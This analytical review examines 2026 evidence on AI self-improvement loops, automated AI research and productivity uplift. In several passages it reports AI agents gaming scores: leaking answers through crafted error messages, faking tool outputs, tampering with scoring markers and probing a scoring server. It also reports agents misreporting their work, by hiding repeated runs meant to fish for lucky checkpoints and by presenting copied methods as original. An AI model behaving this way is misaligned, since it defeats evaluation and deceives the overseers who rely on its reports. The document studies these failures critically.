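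*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) did carry edits forward from one round to the next. Its system, SELFWRITE, has a newer 27-billion-weight Qwen model propose edits to itself in eight parallel sessions per round. The system tests each edit on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one into the weights, and the edited model then writes the next round's edits. The gains over five rounds were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points.

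These add up to 2.5 points, but accuracy on a separate test set rose by only 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%. A gap like this is expected when a system keeps the best of eight candidates, because some candidates score well by luck. The test used four answers to each of 500 problems, so the rise amounts to 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. SELFWRITE is closer to recursive self-improvement than Self-Rewriting is, and its gains are much smaller.

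### The cost of checking changes

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that an agent's model read and wrote to produce and test updates to the agent as it worked through a series of tasks. They called this total the RSI tax. Three elaborate methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, used more tokens on updates than on the tasks themselves in every setting, and in one case almost four times as many.

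Meta-Harness used 74.8% of its self-improvement tokens to check candidate changes, EvoSkill used 78.1% and RRSI used 93.6%.

A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of all three elaborate methods in all four settings, and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the model reads records of its recent failures and revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it sees during later tasks. Nobody tests the note. Compared with an agent that learned nothing between tasks, the simpler method scored 4.7 points higher and used 3.6% more tokens.

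Some of the leads were as small as one task out of 89, and the comparison needs repeat runs. The researchers also adapted EvoSkill to re-test its old candidates as new tasks arrived, which the original method doesn't do. In one setting, this re-testing alone used 497 million tokens, while the tasks used 182 million. The series were also short, and an improvement that uses many tokens has more time to make up for them over thousands of tasks. Still, anyone who claims a gain from an elaborate loop should show that a simple note can't achieve it.

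*Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a similar finding that, with equal feedback and computing budgets, automatic harness improvement doesn't consistently beat giving the model more computing time per task. The same research found that the gains carried over poorly to new tasks, though those from AIDE² and ELITE carried over better.

High testing costs also limit how much a better improver can save. By Amdahl's law, if proposing and writing changes were free, the cost of self-improvement would fall by only about a quarter for Meta-Harness and about 6% for RRSI. Making the rounds much cheaper would require a cheaper way to test the results.

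ELITE avoids most of this drawback, but it still needs its basic checks. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the average score ended at 59.4%, slightly below its starting score.

### When agents game the score

Checking also has to catch reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of the field, describes a case from the Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark that asks an AI agent to build another agent. One agent, unable to solve its task honestly, built a program designed to fail with error messages that contained the correct answers, then submitted those answers. The overview also reports that logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine show it faking tool outputs and tampering with the markers used to score it.

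Self-improvement doesn't always make agents game their scores more. Srikanth and colleagues had AIDE² agents speed up kernels, showing them only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into real training code to see whether the gain survived. By this measure, the original agent gamed the score in 55% of cases, the final one in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. Gaming fell even though the loop had never selected against it, but 32% is still a lot for a system whose next version depends on its scores.

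One change that AIDE² accepted was to the scoring. The new agent included a patch for a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever a single one crashed. This was a legitimate fix, but an agent that can edit its scoring script can presumably also inflate its own scores.

### Do later rounds get faster or cheaper?

| System | Rounds and time | Did gains level off? | Did later rounds get faster or cheaper? |
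|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds in about two weeks | Unclear | Not shown |
| AIDE² | 99 proposals in eight days | Accepted changes became rarer | No |
| ELITE | 10 rounds in 4.9 hours | Yes in one run, less so with a stronger model | Not shown |
| Self-Rewriting | 8 separate sessions of up to three hours | Does not apply | Does not apply, since every session starts afresh |
| SELFWRITE | 5 rounds, total time not given | Mostly, with no gain in the last round | No sign of it |

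AIDE² found its first two improvements within six proposals. The other five took another 79 proposals, or about 16 each, and the last 14 proposals produced none. Each candidate had the same testing budget, so accepted changes took more testing as the run went on.

This slowdown doesn't rule out recursion, because the easiest improvements usually come first. A fairer test compares the improved agent with the original in the same job. Zhang and colleagues did this for the Darwin Gödel Machine by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the self-modifying version improved more. This is good evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents, but it doesn't show that they were faster. The stronger candidates also needed more testing, because the best ones had to attempt up to 200 tasks.

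Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, called the ignition test. They put an improved AIDE² agent in charge of the rewriting in three runs and the engineers' agent in charge of three others, with 50 proposals in each run. The average final grades were almost the same, at 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 proposals, and the engineers' agent after about 40. If that difference held up, self-improvement would have roughly halved the number of proposals needed. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had three runs and the results varied widely between runs. They say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

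Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that most self-improving systems use a fixed program to make the improvements. Their system also revises how it proposes changes, and the same model plays every role in the loop. They tested it on coding and on science questions with fixed answers.

There is some evidence that an improved agent makes better changes, but none of these results shows that the rounds get faster or cheaper. The harness systems also all keep the same underlying model, which limits how much they can improve. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this for future work because training would take so much computing power.

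## Can agents run a research project and find new methods?

People chose the test problems for the self-improving agents in those experiments in advance, so it was mostly clear what counted as an improvement. This is less clear in a research project, where someone has to form hypotheses, design experiments, decide whether a result is real and drop ideas that aren't working. In 2026 several groups gave agents whole research projects. One team of agents almost solved its problem, while others made little or no progress.

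### Can a weak model teach a stronger one?

The near-solution came from Anthropic in April 2026. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to teach it. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

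share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is the strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher. For example, if W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 70%, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The two models were small (half a billion and 4 billion weights), so each training run took less than two hours. The agents never saw the correct answers. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

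Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two people were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent their own, had the people's code to start from and worked for about 90 hours each. The 23% is therefore a baseline, not a measure of the most people could have achieved. Still, the agents recovered almost everything that could be recovered on that dataset.

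Some of their methods were simple. One kept only half of the training examples, chosen mainly by how well the weak teacher's labels matched the way the strong model grouped similar texts, and recovered 75% of the gap. Another recovered 93%. It rewarded the strong model for giving the same verdict when the two chatbot answers swapped places, and this reward requires no correct labels. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. They spent far less time understanding the solutions than they would have needed to devise them themselves.

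They also write that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle "compress months of human research into hours", but their own results suggest that this would be difficult. The agents built on one another's findings, and a single training run could take up to two hours, so even a short chain of experiments could take a working day. Additional agents may also repeat each other's work. Without different starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the two people.

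### Gaming the score, and testing the methods elsewhere

The agents tried to game the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a maths task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to judge whether a program was right, agents ran the program against tests instead.

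Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The team had also used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game. But the agents could check their ideas against the test data as often as they liked, so some of the 97% may come from choosing ideas that happened to suit that data.

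The results on other tasks are better evidence that the methods work. Researchers applied the agents' best method from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting its settings but not its design. It recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, where the best human-tuned result was about half that. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the coding model worse.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by half a point, which is within random variation. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. They suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of reading the large model's preferences. One attempt with one method isn't enough to tell whether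 they are right, but nobody has yet shown that the agents' discoveries help at the scale of a commercial model.

People chose the problem, the measure and the rough starting directions, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

### Matching a published discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a harder test set by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch tested whether agents could discover something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently introduced SDPO in a paper that the agents had never seen.

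Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and no internet access. The agents did everything from proposing ideas to analysing the results, and could continue until they succeeded or gave up.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gains. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of them, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out the part of the method that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

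The agents' reports suggested otherwise. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. A person therefore had to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

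Before Epoch finished the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also didn't match the results when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble making the idea work as well as finding it.

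Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they say progress has been exceptionally fast. Their test covers only one discovery, and it is demanding because Epoch chose a successful paper and most human projects don't produce anything as good. An ordinary researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might well have failed too. The agents' failures when they were given the paper are stronger evidence of a weakness, since researchers often have to rebuild published methods.

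*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, found a similar gap between engineering and research. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents can't have memorised the answers. But two papers is a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own.

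### Choosing the next step

"Research taste" is the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Anthropic tested one part of it, choosing what to do next, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude. In a typical session, the researchers were trying to find out why a training run kept crashing.

Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before the work got back on track. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

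The judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's best model in November 2025) and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview (April 2026).

Anthropic had selected moments when its researchers chose badly, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Even a model with worse judgement could often make a better choice at those moments. Hindsight probably helped the model too, because the judge knew that the researcher's direction had gone wrong, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion and discovered its problems.

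To check whether a Claude judge would simply favour Claude, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which suggests that it was not simply favouring Claude. But this time the researcher had the advantage of hindsight, because their choice was known to have worked.

How a model would compare with a researcher over a whole project depends on how often the researcher goes wrong. Suppose that a share d of the researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong. The model would then have the better suggestion in

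0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of cases. If half the decisions were detours, that would be 42%. To reach 50%, detours would have to make up about 68% of the decisions, which seems unlikely for a competent researcher. This is only a rough calculation, because the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview and many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong.

Anthropic says the 129 moments are not a like-for-like comparison between people and models, and uses them to compare models with each other. They suit that purpose better because every model faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more moments, which is decent evidence of improvement but too few to tell how fast models are improving.

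One way to avoid the selection problem is to give a model two directions without revealing which one went wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 502 decisions from records of agents' work on software and AI research. Some came from detours, and others from points where two attempts at the same task diverged and one turned out better.

To get credit, a model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Detours were harder than the other decisions, so Anthropic's 129 moments may have been difficult for models as well as for people.

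The models' average score was 62.3% when the work so far already contained a decisive clue, but only 21.0% when it took a completed check or substantial further work to show which direction was better. More reasoning didn't help the two models on which Pan and colleagues tested it. Perhaps the only way to answer some of these questions was to run the experiment.

There is less evidence on choosing whole projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. That is about 55 pairs, while random guessing would match on about 46. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

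### Why did some agents do so much better than others?

Anthropic's agents succeeded and Epoch's failed, even though Epoch used newer models. Anthropic's agents had a clear score, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because Epoch's agents also had metrics to improve.

A more likely explanation is that Anthropic's problem left far more room for improvement. The best existing method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, while Epoch's agents started from a strong method and had to match a successful new one. The human work used for comparison also differed, since the people in Anthropic's comparison had spent a week tuning old methods, while the SDPO paper reported a new discovery.

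Anthropic's agents could also try many ideas and get a score for each. Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas may make up for a lack of research taste. This approach depends on each experiment using few resources, as do the loops that speed up training code.

A newer experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tested how much agents can do when the problem and the score are both clear. It separated research decisions from programming by having a model or a human expert choose the experiments for eight AI research tasks, while the same coding agent carried them out. Everyone had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

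Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the human expert to reach the same score, a speed-up of 2.3 times (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The speed-up is in the time for one task, on problems small enough for a single chip. The result is still notable because the advantage came from choosing better experiments, not from writing code faster.

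Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score on four of the tasks, so models had to work out whether they were making progress. The speed-up for the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, from slightly faster than the experts to about half as fast. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the score visible. But if the drop is real, it would help explain why the agents in the July study could do the engineering but not answer the research questions.

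The models also handled random variation worse than the best experts did. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score changed between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check it. Epoch's agents did repeat their runs, but to get a higher score by chance.

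Since December 2025, the best models' speed-up in reaching a given result on TasteVal has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

None of the 540 submissions by AI models that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined published techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% adjustments, 72% combinations and 8% modifications of existing techniques. The lack of invention may therefore be due more to the limit of 40 hours of chip time than to a weakness of AI.

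A lot of useful research doesn't require invention. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with major new ideas arriving years apart, and that AI would speed up research considerably even if it never developed good taste. People would choose the directions and leave the rest to agents, so each researcher could direct far more work. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project worked this way, and TasteVal suggests that newer models could handle more of the decisions within such a project. How much time this saves depends on whether people can trust the results. Epoch's researchers had to go through the agents' work themselves to find out that a reported improvement was only luck.

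## Anthropic's figures on code and researcher output

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published detailed figures about itself in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Such figures can help show how much AI speeds up real development work, whereas tests like Epoch's show what agents can do on problems that researchers set them. Anthropic sells the AI it was describing and, as Fortune (2026) reported, was preparing to go public, so it had a commercial reason to publish impressive numbers. But the essay also gives reasons to discount several of them.

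### More code per engineer

In early 2025 Claude wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but 2024 makes more sense because output per engineer stayed flat until the end of that year. Output then reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026.

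The two figures suggest that 80% is too low an estimate of Claude's share of the code. If engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2024 and up to a fifth of it isn't Claude's, that fifth could be as much as 1.6 times everything they merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than they did then. Anthropic's explanation is that its tracking misses some of Claude's code, and that the rest includes files that other software generates automatically.

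Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Code output is also growing quickly outside Anthropic. Programmers saved about a billion changes to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they and their agents were on course for 14 billion a year, an increase that probably also overstates the gain in productivity.

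The value of the extra code depends on its quality. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their human colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all employees agree. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at the company.

Anthropic also had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The rise is better evidence than the 76% itself, because a lenient judge would probably have been lenient about the older sessions too. Changes in the tasks people gave Claude may explain part of the rise. The success rate also doesn't measure how much time anyone saved.

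### Four years and two hours

The essay's evidence for time savings is mostly examples. The largest is the batch of more than 800 fixes from April 2026, which cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which customers' software uses Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it.

Four years for 800 fixes is a little over one working day per fix, which is believable for bugs in unfamiliar code. The four years are an amount of labour, so 48 people could have made the fixes in a month if the work had been urgent and easy to divide up. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", so it would otherwise have gone without them rather than getting them in 2030.

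The other example is smaller but more relevant to the speed of AI development. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a brief note about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally have taken two to three days, but doesn't say who made that estimate.

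This problem was stopping training jobs, so somebody would have had to solve it, and the time saved was real. Assuming eight-hour workdays, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast as the estimate for a person. However, Anthropic chose this case to illustrate its most open-ended tasks, and about a quarter of sessions on those tasks fail. An average speed-up would have to include the hours people lose on the failures.

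### What 8 times as much code implies

Examples like these can't be added up into an overall speed-up, but the growth in code might help estimate one. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff are getting done if they merge 8 times as much code. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with them.

Kwa estimates "researcher uplift". An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. The simplest version of the calculation uses a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

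U = M^β

Here U is researcher uplift, M is how many times more code people produce, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the work.

The formula also makes an assumption about substitution, which is how easily extra code can take the place of other work. A researcher who can write code very quickly might test fifty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one is best. But when every experiment needs both a new idea and a program to run it, more programs are of little use without more ideas.

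Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that code and other work are needed together, and a high σ means that one can largely replace the other. The general formula is

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

where g is how many times more code a person produces in an hour of coding. When σ is 1, it reduces to the simpler formula.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ. But the growth in code equals g multiplied by the change in time spent coding, and Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. For each value of σ, only one value of g then gives 8 times as much code:

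| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Code per hour of coding (g) | Share of time spent coding, previously 50% | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If σ is 0.5, AI makes coding 23.3 times as fast, but each extra line is worth little, so researchers cut the share of their time spent coding from 50% to 17%. Code output still rises eightfold, because 23.3 × 17/50 is about 8. If σ is 2, AI makes coding only 4.8 times as fast, but the extra code is valuable, so researchers raise that share from 50% to 83%. Code output again rises eightfold, because 4.8 × 83/50 is about 8.

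The uplift is nearly the same for both ways of working, even though researchers gain mostly from the time that fast coding frees up in one and mostly from the code itself in the other. This is partly a coincidence, because the effects of changing σ almost cancel out when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's 8-fold growth. If Anthropic's code output keeps growing, the estimate will depend more on σ.

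Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which σ is zero and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work takes half the time, instant code could at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa concludes that code can replace other work to some extent. But the rise could also mean that people are producing a lot of code that doesn't advance their research, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time well.

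The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa set it at one half because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2 if the share was one third and 4.3 if it was 70%.

AI probably speeds up important code less than unimportant code. When Kwa assumed this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could be lower still if Claude uses more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

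People also write some code only because it has become so easy. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one quick check. Kwa thinks such code would have to make up a very large part of the total to bring the uplift below 2, and estimates the uplift at about 2.5.

Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measurement. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush also points out that the figure counts everyone who contributes code, so if the biggest increases were among people who build products, research would have sped up by less.

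Anthropic could resolve much of this disagreement by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use. Until then, an uplift of 1.5 to 3 seems a fair reading of the eightfold figure.

### Can people judge their own speed-up?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its best model. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

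The poll was larger than the previous one, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied mainly on that survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate entry-level research jobs. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small size and the framing of its questions. METR also doubted that people can answer such questions accurately.

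That doubt comes from METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects (software whose code anyone can use). METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial ran from February to June 2025 with models far weaker than today's, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The misjudgement is more relevant, because newer models don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

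METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results came out in February 2026 in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
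| From August 2025 | 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out that AI made no difference. But by then the study design no longer worked well, because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, so the data left out tasks that would have shown a tenfold speed-up.

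METR therefore considers the later figures a likely lower bound. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some developers off. Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the ones that drop out. METR's later experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoided it by giving everyone the same task, but nobody in it worked without AI. The best measurements of uplift over no AI are therefore old, biased downwards or self-reported.

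### Speed and value

People may also overstate their gains by reporting how much faster they work instead of how much more valuable their work has become. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked one question about how much faster AI made them and three about how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the three questions about value.

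METR gives an example of how the two can differ. A researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so AI makes it nearly 4 times faster. But the researcher would never have built the website without AI, and it hardly advances the research.

So one easy side project a week is enough to produce a number like the one from Anthropic's poll. Anthropic tried to prevent this by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. That excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but it doesn't clearly exclude extra charts and tools within an ordinary project. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that such extra tasks made up 27% of the work they did with Claude.

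Answers about value may be inflated too. Seven people in METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample wasn't representative either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The survey may have attracted people with unusually strong views about AI.

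Still, an error as large as the one METR found in 2025 wouldn't eliminate a fourfold gain. The developers in that trial thought AI made them about 1.2 times as fast, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4. Dividing Anthropic's 4 by that factor leaves a little under 3. The error may have changed since then, and this is still a gain in output, which may exceed the gain in value.

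### From researcher output to faster progress

Even a correct uplift figure wouldn't show how much faster AI itself is improving. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety research organisation, makes this point about the same poll. Anthropic had first published the result in Mythos Preview's system card, with little explanation of what people were estimating. The essay lists four possibilities:

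- Serial labour acceleration: AI is as useful as making every employee work that many times faster at everything. This is Kwa's researcher uplift.
- Parallel labour acceleration: AI is as useful as having that many times more employees. This is worth less, because extra people can't always divide up the work.
- Current work acceleration: without AI, the same work would take that many times longer. The website example and the four years of bug fixes belong here.
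- Share of work done by AI, such as the 80% of code. Turning this into any of the other three is difficult.

Redwood Research's own guess for serial labour acceleration with Mythos Preview was only about 1.55. Its estimate of the effect on AI progress rests on two assumptions. Researchers also need experiment compute, so faster researchers with the same chips speed up research by less than their own uplift. And only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research, while the remaining third comes from using more computing power for training. In a formula:

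speed-up of AI progress = 2/3 × U^0.55 + 1/3

An uplift of 4 would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, Kwa's 2.5 about 1.4 times, and Redwood Research's 1.55 about 1.2 times. Doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of 5.3. The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and the essay describes anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. With Kwa's uplift, that range would make progress between 1.2 and 1.6 times as fast. On these estimates, 8 times as much code corresponds to a much smaller increase in the rate of progress.

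In April, Anthropic thought the effect was weaker still. Mythos Preview's system card estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift the company was seeing. If that uplift was the poll result, the required uplift would be around 40. Redwood Research thought an uplift of 40 would far more than double progress.

Anthropic's later reports fit the lower threshold better. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 still placed the model well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Neither judgement rules out a large speed-up, because a tool can make people much faster long before it can replace them.

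In a new risk report published in August, the company said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of merged code and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher but could plausibly exceed 2.

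If the April and August reports measured the same thing, either uplift rose enormously in four months or the April threshold was far too high. The second seems much more likely. METR had access to the private version and other internal data, including evidence on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

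## OpenAI's figures on delegated research tasks

OpenAI has tried to measure how often agents can complete the tasks its researchers give them without human intervention, which Anthropic's figures on code and productivity don't show. It published the results in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) on 6 September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

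### How OpenAI scores a task

In September, OpenAI described using an AI agent as a classifier that reads records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, but does not time a person doing the same work for comparison. It also tracks how often the researcher had to intervene. According to a LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*, the team sampled a random 2% of conversations from January to July.

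*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also uses an automated pipeline to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. This method is weaker than METR's, because METR pays professionals to attempt many of its tasks. But if the estimates are wrong by the same factor every month, the trend should be more reliable than the exact percentages.

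The September analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If the 46% figure also excludes them, the true success rate could be quite different. For example, if a fifth of sessions were uncertain, the agents would have clearly succeeded in 37% of all sessions, and the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on how many of the uncertain sessions succeeded.

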